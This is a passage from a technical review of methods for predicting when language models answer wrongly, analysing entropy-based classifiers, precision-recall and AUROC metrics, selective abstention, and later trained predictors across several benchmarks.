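That last difference could be large. Ngu and colleagues do not say how they marked partly right answers on DRAW-1K. Their base rate of 0.185 is close to the 0.20 that Shakarian and colleagues got when they counted partly right answers as successes, and far from the 0.487 when they counted them as failures. Either Ngu and colleagues used the looser rule, or GPT-3.5 did much better with their prompts and a majority vote over 20 responses.

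The looser rule would also make failures easier to predict in one respect. A problem with two unknowns gives the model two chances to get a number right, and Gini impurity reflects how many numbers the responses contain, so a classifier could use it to help predict failures. The effect was probably small, because removing only Gini impurity changed the results little.

### An inconsistent row

The ten-layer network's results on the last-letter task don't fit together. Accuracy is an average of the two recalls, weighted by the number of failures and successes:

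$$\text{accuracy} = rb + s(1-b) \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{s - \text{accuracy}}{s - r}$$

On CSQA this gives 0.389, the same as before, and on DRAW-1K it gives 0.18. On the last-letter task it gives

$$b = \frac{0.613 - 0.657}{0.613 - 0.738} = 0.35$$

which is far from the 0.454 that precision implies. Rounding to three decimals could move the result by only about 0.01.

If the paper reports averages over several training runs, the row's precision could differ slightly from the value implied by the average recalls without being a mistake. But accuracy on a fixed test set must still match the recalls, because it's a weighted sum of the two in every run. With a base rate of 0.44, the network's accuracy should be about 0.668. The paper prints 0.657, which is also the accuracy of the five-layer network in the row above, so it may be a copying error.

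The conclusion is the same wherever the mistake is. With the 0.44 implied by the other four classifiers, the gain over random flagging would be 1.39 times instead of 1.35.

### A classifier that never flags anything

On DRAW-1K, always predicting "correct" gives an accuracy of 0.815. All five classifiers tested score lower, including the ten-layer network, which has an accuracy of 0.762 even though Ngu and colleagues write that they trained it "to optimize accuracy".

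| Benchmark | Always predicting "correct" | Ten-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.611 | 0.667 |
| DRAW-1K | 0.815 | 0.762 |
| Last letters | about 0.55 | 0.657 |

This is mostly a result of balanced training, and the DRAW-1K classifier can still be useful. Per 1,000 questions, the network catches 128 failures and raises 181 false alarms. It is the better choice whenever missing a failure is more than about 1.4 times (181/128) as bad as a false alarm. That condition is easily met where an unnoticed wrong answer does real harm and a check takes a minute.

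The paper reports that 91.9% of the DRAW-1K answers that the network left unflagged were right, so their error rate was about 8%, compared with 18.5% for all answers. To reach that lower rate, a system would have to withhold or check 31% of its answers. Setting aside a similar share on CSQA reduces the error rate only from 39% to 30%.

### The best AUPRC

The best result in the abstract is an AUPRC of 0.703, but the paper does not specify which benchmark produced it. The other reported numbers suggest it was the last-letter task. For that task, the paper reports precision above 0.8 at low recall, and its table lists precision of 0.613 at a recall of 0.738. At full recall, precision must equal the base rate. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.68, or a little more because 0.8 is a minimum.

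The same method gives an area of about 0.51 for DRAW-1K. For CSQA, even a curve that started at perfect precision would have an area of only about 0.63. These are rough estimates, but only the last-letter task comes near 0.703.

It also has the highest chance-level score. Random flagging would score about 0.45, so the best AUPRC is 1.55 times chance. If the estimate for DRAW-1K is about right, its AUPRC is 2.7 times chance, which is a larger relative gain even though the AUPRC itself is lower.

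### What the ablation shows about the features

In an ablation, Ngu and colleagues retrained the ten-layer network without some of its features to find out how much each contributed. Dropping either entropy or Gini impurity alone made little difference to the results, but dropping both, which left only centroid distance, made them much worse, most of all on DRAW-1K.

That fits the earlier evidence that embeddings handle numbers badly. It also shows that the counts of matching answers contribute most of the predictive power, at least where answers are numbers.

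The ablation does not show whether a trained classifier was necessary. The simplest alternative is to rank the questions by raw entropy and flag those at the top, which requires labelled questions only to choose a threshold. Ngu and colleagues report no precision-recall curve for this method, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain over random flagging came from the training and how much from the features.

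Training a classifier probably added little to using entropy alone. If the risk of failure rises with entropy, any classifier that learns this correctly will rank the questions as entropy does and have the same precision-recall curve. A network could improve on that ranking only by using information in the other features that entropy lacks, such as the distances between embeddings or the number of answers per response, or by learning that the usual trend reverses among the most scattered responses. AdaBoost and networks of different depths gave similar results, which suggests that these improvements were small, but a curve for entropy alone would have settled the question.

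### Results for one model and one set of prompts

All these figures describe GPT-3.5 in 2023, and even for that model the base rate of failure depends heavily on the prompt. In the prompt-selection experiment described earlier, which used 100 questions from each benchmark, choosing the prompt by entropy lowered the failure rate on CSQA by 0.04, a relative reduction of 14%. The average prompt must therefore have failed on about 0.04/0.14, or 29%, of questions. On DRAW-1K, the failure rate fell by 0.17, or 45%, which implies an average of about 38%. On the last-letter task, every prompt failed more than half the time.

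Diao and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5 with prompts that included worked examples of the reasoning, and graded one response per question. Each of their last-letter questions used four words.

| Benchmark | Classifier experiment | Average prompt in the prompt experiment | Diao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.39 | about 0.29 | 0.20–0.25 |
| DRAW-1K | 0.185 | about 0.38 | not tested |
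| Last letters | about 0.45 | above 0.50 | 0.18–0.19 |

Better prompts would also have changed the classifiers' precision. If the CSQA network kept the same recall and false alarm rate while the base rate fell to 0.20, its precision would drop from 0.59 to 0.36. On the last-letter task, a base rate of 0.18 would cut precision from 0.61 to about 0.30. In practice, better prompts would also change how the responses scatter, so the network would need retraining and its recall could rise or fall.

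## Precision when only the likeliest errors are flagged

At its default threshold, the ten-layer network from 2023 flags 30% to 55% of questions, depending on the benchmark. A user who has time to check only a few answers would raise the threshold to flag only the riskiest ones. At thresholds where recall is below 0.2, Ngu and colleagues report precision above 0.7 on DRAW-1K and above 0.8 on the last-letter task. They give no such figure for CSQA.

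The base rates of wrong answers derived above are about 0.185 for DRAW-1K and 0.45 for the last-letter task. Flagging is about 3.8 times as precise as random flagging on DRAW-1K and 1.8 times as precise on the last-letter task, so the gain over random is larger on DRAW-1K even though precision is lower there. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions, assuming that the strict threshold has a recall of exactly 0.2 and a precision of exactly 0.7 on DRAW-1K and 0.8 on the last-letter task.

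| Benchmark and threshold | Flags | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAW-1K, strict | 53 | 37 | 148 | 16 | 3.8 times |
| DRAW-1K, default | 309 | 128 | 57 | 181 | 2.2 times |
| Last letters, strict | 114 | 91 | 363 | 23 | 1.8 times |
| Last letters, default | 546 | 335 | 119 | 211 | 1.35 times |

The strict threshold is more precise, but it misses at least four in five failures. Withholding the 53 riskiest DRAW-1K answers would lower the error rate among the rest only from 18.5% to about 16%, whereas withholding every answer flagged at the default threshold would lower it to 8%. Moving from the strict threshold to the default adds 256 flags and catches 91 more failures. The precision of those extra flags is 0.36, about twice the base rate, so a user with time for more checks has good reason to check them too.

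### Why the first flags are the most precise

The questions that look riskiest are mostly those with widely scattered responses. Suppose 20 responses to a math problem contain 12 different numbers, and the most common number occurs four times. That number is rarely right, because the model would have to get the other 16 attempts wrong without giving any single wrong answer as often as the right one. A lower threshold also flags questions with milder disagreement, where the most common answer is more often right.

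Rearranging the formula for precision $P$ at base rate $b$ shows how much more often failures are above the threshold than successes:

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false alarm rate}} = \frac{P\,(1-b)}{(1-P)\,b}$$

On DRAW-1K this ratio is about 10 at the strict threshold and 3 at the default, compared with about 5 and 2 on the last-letter task. Because the ratio corrects for the base rate, these figures show that the strict flags separate failures from successes better on DRAW-1K than on the last-letter task, despite their lower precision on DRAW-1K.

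Precision can start low at the strictest threshold and rise as the threshold falls. Hughes-Oliver (2018) proves in *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* that precision never rises as the threshold falls if a higher score is always stronger evidence of failure. A score based on centroid distance alone might not meet this condition on CSQA, where the model failed less often on questions with the most scattered responses than on those with moderately scattered ones.

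### Seven failures among ten flags

Precision at low recall is hard to measure because it depends on very few questions. If the DRAW-1K test set had the standard 200 questions, and so about 37 failures, a recall of 0.2 would mean catching about seven of them. At a precision of 0.7, those seven would come from about ten flagged questions.

A standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

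$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.7$, $n = 10$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval runs from 0.40 to 0.89. The more conservative Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.35 to 0.93. Both lie well above the base rate of 0.185, so the flags almost certainly beat random flagging. But both include 0.414, the precision at the default threshold, so ten flags are weak evidence that the strict threshold is more precise. Grading one answer differently would change the measured precision to 0.6 or 0.8.

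Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 on either side would take around 80 flags. At the same recall and base rate, that would require about 1,500 test questions, more than DRAW-1K contains. The last-letter result is probably more reliable, because a fifth of that benchmark is 600 questions. At a recall of 0.2, these would give about 68 flags and an interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.87.

The start of the curve is especially erratic. Boyd, Eng and Page point out in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve* (2013) that it begins at a precision of 1 if the model answers the highest-scoring question wrongly and at 0 if it answers correctly.

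Tied scores also make precision jump as the threshold changes. If four questions share the highest entropy and three of them are failures, the first possible threshold flags all four, with a precision of 0.75. More data may not help. Hughes-Oliver simulated scores with only a few possible values and found that, even with 1,000 cases, the estimates of precision fell into two clusters at the points where the true curve jumps. The ten-layer network's scores should have fewer ties than raw entropy, because centroid distance can differ between questions with the same answer counts.

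Researchers also have to decide how to join the points on a precision-recall curve. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) shows that straight lines exaggerate precision. In its example with 20 positive cases, one threshold catches five positives with five false alarms, and a lower one catches ten with 30 false alarms. Between these thresholds, each extra positive adds five false alarms. Catching eight positives therefore produces 20 false alarms and a precision of 0.29, whereas a straight line gives 0.35. In an extreme case, where the curve had only one measured point between its two ends, straight lines gave an area under the curve of 0.50 instead of 0.031.

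The earlier rough AUPRC estimates for the 2023 benchmarks are somewhat too high because they joined points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines. Davis and Goadrich's method lowers the estimate from 0.51 to 0.46 for DRAW-1K and from 0.68 to 0.65 for the last-letter task. The last-letter task is still the only benchmark that comes near the published best of 0.703.

### When failures become rare

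As models improve, flags become less precise unless false alarms fall too. At the default threshold on DRAW-1K, the ten-layer network has a recall of 0.69 and a false alarm rate of 0.222. If both stayed the same while the share of wrong answers fell to 2%, precision would be

$$\frac{0.69 \times 0.02}{0.69 \times 0.02 + 0.222 \times 0.98} = 0.06$$

Out of 1,000 questions, the network would catch 14 of the 20 failures and raise 218 false alarms. The strict threshold, with a recall of 0.2 and a false alarm rate of about 0.019, would do better but still give mostly false alarms:

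| Base rate | Precision, default threshold | Precision, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.185 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

At a base rate of 0.02, a precision of 0.06 is three times chance, compared with 2.2 times on the original DRAW-1K results. Yet a person checking the flagged answers would find only about one error in every 17. Restoring a precision of 0.41 at the same recall would require cutting the false alarm rate from 22% to 2%. Even an excellent classifier has low precision when failures are rare enough. Hughes-Oliver gives the example of a classifier that catches 99% of positives and flags only 1% of negatives. If one case in 1,000 is positive, its precision is 0.09.

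In practice, both rates would change. A stronger model may give more consistent right answers, which would reduce false alarms, but its remaining errors may also be more consistent, which would reduce recall. Both seem to have happened when GPT-5 took the law school admission test, where flagging every disagreement would have raised only two false alarms but missed both errors.

### Answering only when the risk looks low

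The same scores can serve the opposite purpose. Instead of checking the riskiest answers, a system can answer only the questions that look safest and decline the others. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. If the system declines every flagged question,

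$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{b\,(1-\text{recall})}{\text{coverage}}$$

Systems should be compared at the same coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate without improving any decision. Declining half the questions at random halves the number of wrong answers users see, but the remaining answers are no more reliable.

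Success at flagging errors does not guarantee success at finding safe answers, because the two tasks depend on opposite ends of the ranking. Here are two invented detectors, each applied to 1,000 questions with 200 failures:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 100 riskiest-looking questions | 90 | 50 |
| Failures among the next 500 | 70 | 146 |
| Failures among the 400 safest-looking | 40 | 4 |
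| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| AUPRC | 0.54 | 0.37 |

A is the better choice for someone who can check 100 answers, because it finds 90 errors where B finds 50. A system that answers only the safest 400 questions needs B, because its selective risk would be 1% with B and 10% with A. A stricter threshold can't lower these risks if all 400 questions have the same score, as happens with entropy when the sampled responses to each question all agree.

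AUPRC strongly favours A because it gives most weight to the riskiest-looking questions. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, make this precise. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen failure, $F(t)$ the share of successes that score higher and $S(t)$ the share of all questions that score higher. Then, if $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over failures,

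$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[F(t)] \qquad\qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-b)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{S(t)}\right]$$

Because the false alarm rate is divided by $S(t)$, the share of questions flagged at threshold $t$, a given rate lowers precision ten times as much when 5% of questions are flagged as when 50% are.

Davis and Goadrich show that AUROC and AUPRC can rank two curves in opposite orders. In their example with 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases, one curve has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while another has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of 0.038. They recommend precision-recall curves when positives are rare, as do Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. McDermott and colleagues object that the choice of AUPRC should depend on the use, not on rarity. AUPRC suits a person who checks the top of the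 list. When a missed failure is much worse than a false alarm, a measure should reward improvements among the low scores, however rare failures are.

Real systems show the same gap between average performance and performance at strict limits. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, a May 2026 paper, compares scoring answers by their average log-likelihood with having the model verify its own answers. For Qwen-7B on the ARC-Challenge science questions, switching from log-likelihood to self-verification cut the error rate at 80% coverage from 37% to 27%. At a maximum error rate of 10%, it raised coverage from 0.9% to 46%.

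### Entropy and strict error targets

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested whether uncertainty scores could keep a system's error rate below a chosen target. They used 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and MedicalQA. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions. For each question, a judge model graded one response generated at temperature 0.1, and the researchers computed semantic entropy from ten more generated at temperature 1.

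Phillips and colleagues also tried two scores that need no repeated sampling. One was the average negative log-likelihood of the marked response. The other was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether semantic entropy would be high.

They then trained a second probe to predict directly whether the answer would be correct, using the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They used logistic regression to combine this probe with each entropy score in turn. For each error target from 5% to 30%, they used 150 calibration questions to choose the threshold that let the model answer the most questions without exceeding the target, then measured the actual error rate on 150 test questions.

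The entropy scores failed most clearly with Ministral 8B on BioASQ. The model got about half the questions wrong, and semantic entropy was good at ranking wrong answers above correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.81 and an AUPRC of 0.80. Yet none of the entropy scores could bring the error rate down to 15% at any useful coverage. When Phillips and colleagues tuned the threshold to a strict target error rate, the error rate on test questions stayed well above that target.

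Adding the correctness probe to semantic entropy lowered this floor and brought the error rates closer to their targets, but it didn't improve the overall ranking. AUPRC and AUROC both stayed at 0.79. The differences in error rates are small for 150 test questions, though they fit the argument that AUROC and AUPRC can miss a change among the safest-looking answers.

In a plot for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers have a semantic entropy of zero, so no entropy threshold can separate them. The probe can help because it gives these answers different scores and often rates the wrong ones as riskier. For this model, combining the probe with semantic entropy raised AUROC from 0.84 to 0.91.

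Semantic entropy does not always need the probe. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy alone brought the error rate below 15% at useful coverage, and adding the probe made the results slightly worse. Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally improves on entropy alone, but their detailed results support this much more strongly for the two scores that take little compute than for semantic entropy. The table shows how many of the 12 pairs of model and question set improved on each of two measures. The first is the area under the risk-coverage curve minus the area for a perfect ranking, and the second is the average gap between the target and actual error rates.

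| Entropy score combined with the correctness probe | Pairs with a smaller excess area | Pairs with a smaller gap from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of one response | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Probe for semantic entropy | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Semantic entropy from ten samples | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The gap is an imperfect measure of safety because it counts an error rate five points below the target as just as bad as one five points above, although only the second exceeds the target. MedicalQA also distorts the comparison, because the models answered only 17% to 23% of its questions correctly, and some combinations classified almost no answers as safe enough to give.

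The correctness probe requires labelled questions and access to the model's activations, which commercial services generally do not provide. Phillips and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently.

### How low the error floor lies

The lowest error rate that agreement can reach depends heavily on the questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured it for four models from different families, a stricter test than agreement among samples from one model. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all four agreed on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those. Unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Unanimity is the strictest possible requirement, so agreement alone could not have brought the error rate below 23% on GPQA or 30% on MMLU-Pro.

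A system can lower the error rate further only by using information beyond the vote. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes a method for medical questions that checks whether the reasons behind a unanimous answer support one another, then tests the answer against retrieved counter-evidence. With a target of at most 15% error, the method answered 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9% of its answers were wrong.

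Showing that a system meets a strict target also takes a lot of data. In the same study of four-model panels, unanimous answers on the 2024 AIME competition were all correct. But the panel agreed on only ten of the exam's 30 problems, so the true error rate for unanimous answers could still be as high as 26%, by a one-sided 95% bound.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, build such bounds into the choice of threshold. For each candidate threshold, they count the wrong answers among the calibration questions it would accept and calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate. They choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this bound below the target. If $n$ accepted answers include no errors, the exact bound at confidence $1-\delta$ is

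$$1 - \delta^{1/n}$$

A single threshold fixed in advance must accept at least 59 calibration answers, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 5%. Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so Dong and Shinnou's proof divides $\delta$, the allowed 5% chance of a false guarantee, by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, the minimum rises to 117. Their printed algorithm omits this division and takes its candidates from the calibration data, so the proof does not cover it.

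By this standard, the 150 calibration questions that Phillips and colleagues used for each model and question set are too few for a 5% target with 20 candidate thresholds. Their most accurate combination, Ministral on TriviaQA, got about 72% of the questions right, or roughly 107 of 150, so even a perfect ranking would fall short of the 117 correct answers needed. In such cases, Dong and Shinnou's method reports that the target is unattainable instead of choosing a threshold.

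## Other trained predictors, stronger baselines and transfer

Ngu and colleagues did not compare their classifiers with a ranking by entropy alone, but later researchers compared trained predictors with untrained scores. The trained predictors usually did better on the benchmark that supplied their training labels, but their advantage often shrank or disappeared on new benchmarks.

### Changing the prompt as well as the sample

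Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, trained a classifier on features of a model's responses, without token probabilities. Unlike Ngu and colleagues, they also changed the prompt. An answer that changes when the prompt is reworded is probably less reliable than one that stays the same. They provoked variation in six ways:

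| Method | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Stochastic decoding | Leave the prompt alone and generate five responses: three by random sampling, one by always taking the likeliest token, and one by beam search, which keeps several partial responses and returns the likeliest |
| Paraphrasing | Translate the text into French and back into English |
| Sentence permutation | Reorder up to five sentences that contain names |
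| Entity amplification | Repeat a sentence that contains a name three times |
| Stopword removal | Delete common words such as "the" and "are", but keep negations |
| Split response | Cut one response into two parts and check whether they contradict each other |

The changes apply to the passage that comes with the question, or to the question itself if there is no passage. An entailment model classified over 99% of the altered prompts for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, as following from the originals. This check would not catch a passage that had only lost the sentence with the answer, because the original still implies the shortened version.

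For each of the five methods that generate new responses, Pedapati and colleagues collected five responses and computed the number of semantic sets and the average lexical similarity. This gives ten features from 25 responses. An eleventh feature is the highest probability of contradiction between two parts of a response. It probably contributed little, because it needs a response of at least two sentences and most prompts asked for responses of fewer than five words.

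They then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. For each pair of model and question set, they trained it on 1,000 labelled questions and tested it on the remaining 6,800 to 9,600. They counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE score against the reference was above 0.3.

### What the labels added

The untrained competitors were semantic entropy, the number of semantic sets, lexical similarity, the three graph scores of Lin and colleagues, and the average of five confidence ratings that the model stated in words. These are the AUROCs for GPT-4 and Mistral 7B:

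| Question set | Model | Best untrained score | Classifier, 250 labels | Classifier, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| CoQA | GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SQuAD | Mistral | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| CoQA | Mistral | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
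| Natural Questions | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With 1,000 labels, the classifier beat the best untrained score in all 16 pairs of model and question set, by 0.07 on average. The gain was only about 0.035 for GPT-4, the strongest of the four models. GPT-4's best untrained score was always its stated confidence, which isn't a diversity feature and wasn't among the classifier's inputs. With 250 labels, the classifier won in 13 pairs, tied in two and lost in one (GPT-4 on TriviaQA).

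The classifier's probabilities were also well calibrated, differing from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.01 to 0.06 on the question sets. But a higher AUROC did not always mean better decisions about which answers to withhold. For Mistral on CoQA, the classifier had a slightly higher AUROC than the best untrained score, but lower accuracy on the remaining answers when averaged over a range of withholding rates (0.61 against 0.64).

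### Did the extra queries or the marking rule produce the gain?

Generating twenty-five responses takes five times as much computation as generating five, so the comparison could be unfair to the untrained scores. Pedapati and colleagues repeated it with the same number of queries for every method. No untrained score's AUROC changed by more than 0.01, so extra responses alone do not explain the gain.

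Two possible explanations remain, the altered prompts and the training. In the logistic regression fitted for Flan-UL2 on SQuAD, only lexical similarity after reordering the sentences had a non-negligible weight. A logistic regression with one feature ranks questions in the same order as the feature itself, so nearly all of the improvement from 0.70 to 0.80 must have come from reordering the sentences, and a user could have achieved it without labels. On TriviaQA and CoQA, however, lexical similarity among responses to the unchanged prompt had the largest weight for all four models.

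A more serious objection is that word overlap is used both as a feature and to mark the answers. Suppose the reference answer is "USA" and a model's responses include "America" and "United States". The responses share no words, so lexical similarity is low and the classifier predicts a failure. They share no words with the reference either, so the marking rule records a failure. The prediction then counts as a success even though the model answered correctly.

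In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed how such shared errors distort results. They tested eight uncertainty methods with seven marking rules. Response length alone competed well under rules based on word overlap but came last under judge models, which agreed best with human marks on 450 responses. Ielanskyi and colleagues similarly found that answer length ranked among the top three of 14 methods in 31% of cases, and in 56% when they chose the marking rule that favoured it most.

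Length is probably a small problem for Pedapati and colleagues. If a response of $n$ words contains a one-word reference, its ROUGE score is $2/(n+1)$, which stays above the 0.3 cutoff up to five words, so short answers are rarely marked wrong just for extra words. Synonyms and near misses remain a problem, and the team used a different marker, GPT-4, only on news summaries. There, the classifier beat the best untrained score for one summarizing model (0.81 against 0.77 and 0.79 against 0.75) but not for the other (0.64 against 0.64 and 0.61 against 0.63). The pattern was similar with ROUGE. Without a similar check on the question sets, the average gain of 0.07 there may be too high.

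### Adding token probabilities to agreement

Thoria and colleagues avoid the marking problem by using questions with exact answers. Their features describe how spread out the token probabilities are while the model writes a single response. At each token, they record the entropy, the gap between the two most likely tokens, the negative log-probability of the most likely token, the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability, and the share of candidate tokens nearly as likely as the top one. They take the mean and maximum of each measure over the response, which gives ten features for a logistic regression with balanced class weights.

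They compared these features with agreement among 15 responses on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, for three models. Agreement had an AUPRC of about 0.78 and the token features about 0.42. Combining the two improved on agreement alone by 0.026 for Gemma 4 31B, 0.035 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.045 for Qwen3.5-122B. The confidence intervals for all three gains include zero, which isn't surprising with 198 questions and few failures. It is mildly encouraging that all three gains are positive, but they aren't independent evidence because the models answered the same questions.

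Token features from one response might be more useful for deciding which questions to sample the other 14 responses for. For Gemma, skipping the extra samples on the 30% of questions that looked safest missed none of the 20 questions on which the majority vote failed. Skipping 30% at random would have missed about six. This worked only after Thoria and colleagues removed everything the model wrote after its final answer. With that text left in, skipping 20% of the questions missed 35% of Gemma's failures, which is worse than skipping at random.

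They exclude combinations of model and benchmark from their main analysis if the model fails on fewer than 15% or more than 60% of questions. Below 15%, there may be too few failures to estimate AUPRC reliably. For example, Qwen3.5-9B failed on 1.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which is about 15 of 1,319 questions. Above 60%, they consider the signal too noisy.

But their rule excludes a case only if its AUROC is also below 0.55, so it removes cases where the detector worked badly and keeps others with similar failure rates where it worked. This makes the remaining results look better than a user should expect. It also leaves open how well the method would work for a very accurate model, whose rare failures are the hardest to find.

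### Six signals against agreement alone

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether a combination of signals beats agreement on benchmarks excluded from its training data. The study covers three families of open models in eight settings. Two Qwen3 models each account for two settings, one with reasoning on and one with it off. In each setting, the model answered each of 1,171 questions eight times at temperature 0.6.

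The six signals were agreement, response length, the entropy of the answer tokens, the log-probability of the answer, a count of hedging words such as "maybe", and a probe of the model's internal activations. Althoubi fitted a linear combination of them on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and tested it on two mathematics competitions, AIME and AMC, and two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

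| Model | AUROC of agreement, all five benchmarks | Gain from combining, all five | Gain, four unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.869 | +0.028 | +0.028 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.887 | +0.000 | −0.017 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 0.884 | +0.015 | +0.014 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 0.890 | +0.021 | +0.030 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.878 | +0.014 | −0.003 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 0.898 | −0.001 | −0.014 |
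| Gemma-3-12B | 0.855 | +0.020 | −0.002 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.845 | −0.004 | −0.039 |
| Mean | | +0.0118 | −0.0003 |

The combination gained 0.0118 on average when the training benchmark was included. On unseen benchmarks it lost 0.0003, and it did worse than agreement alone in five of the eight settings. Althoubi concludes that the apparent advantage came from fitting the training benchmark.

That conclusion fits the average, but results differed between reasoning and non-reasoning settings. On unseen benchmarks, three of the four reasoning settings gained, while all four non-reasoning settings lost. With so few models this could be chance, but it's a reason to test combinations again before giving up on them for reasoning models.

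The fitted weights show why the gains are small. Agreement had the largest weight in every setting, and hedging and answer-token entropy mostly had weights close to zero. The weight on the answer's log-probability changed sign between settings. For Qwen3-8B, it was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on, so with the other signals held fixed, a more probable answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning off but less likely with reasoning on. A classifier trained in one of these settings would therefore adjust its predictions in the wrong direction for this signal when applied to the other.

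The same signals did not help to choose a better answer. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting the vote by confidence, and none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat the plain majority vote after a correction for multiple tests. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, however, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) got a better balance of accuracy and cost than majority voting on three data sets. They trained a ranking model on five features of the candidate answers, including their frequency and the consistency of the reasoning behind them. Their task was to pick the best of several answers, so the result doesn't show that the model can flag questions for which every candidate is wrong.

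### Response length as a baseline

A still simpler baseline counts the tokens in a response and treats longer responses as more likely to be wrong. It needs only one response and doesn't require labels or token probabilities. It can work because difficult problems take more steps and because a model that is stuck tends to keep writing.

Althoubi found that response length predicted wrong answers on MATH-500 with AUROCs from 0.838 to 0.929. The AUROCs ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 across the three mathematics benchmarks, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on the multiple-choice ones. An earlier study by Devic and colleagues had attributed the predictive value of length to training for reasoning. However, Althoubi's highest AUROC on MATH-500 came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no such training, so the kind of question probably matters more than the training.

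These results do not have the problem that Santilli and colleagues found, because Althoubi marked answers by exact match, which does not depend on the length of the response. There are two exceptions. Gemma sometimes answered a multiple-choice question with a computed value instead of a letter, and these responses were long and marked wrong. Other responses were cut off at the 32,768-token limit. On AIME, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on gave no usable answer in 7.8% of responses, which made up more than a quarter of those marked wrong. Cut-off responses are easy to detect by their length, but also by a program that checks whether they contain an answer.

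Other features can also be proxies for length. For example, longer responses contain more hedging words. Counting hedging words gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but after Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance.

Agreement still predicted errors better than length, but it requires eight times as many responses. For the four Qwen3 settings on MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.84 to 0.87 for length. A length cutoff chosen on one benchmark may also be useless on another. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on averaged 5,251 tokens on MATH-500 and 16,058 on AIME, so a cutoff of 10,000 tokens would flag unusually long responses on MATH-500 and perhaps most responses on AIME.

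### A ceiling from lucky guesses

On multiple-choice questions, a model that doesn't know the answer will sometimes guess it. No feature of its responses can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, which limits how high any AUROC can go. Althoubi derives this limit by assuming that the model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If the chance of a lucky guess is $c$, the model's accuracy $a$ is

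$$a = K + (1-K)\,c \qquad\text{so}\qquad K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Of the correct answers, a share $K/a$ comes from knowledge and a share $(1-K)c/a$ from luck. A perfect signal ranks every known answer as safer than every failure, but it can order a lucky guess and a failure only by tossing a coin. The ceiling is therefore

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Substituting for $K$ gives a form that needs only the accuracy and the chance rate:

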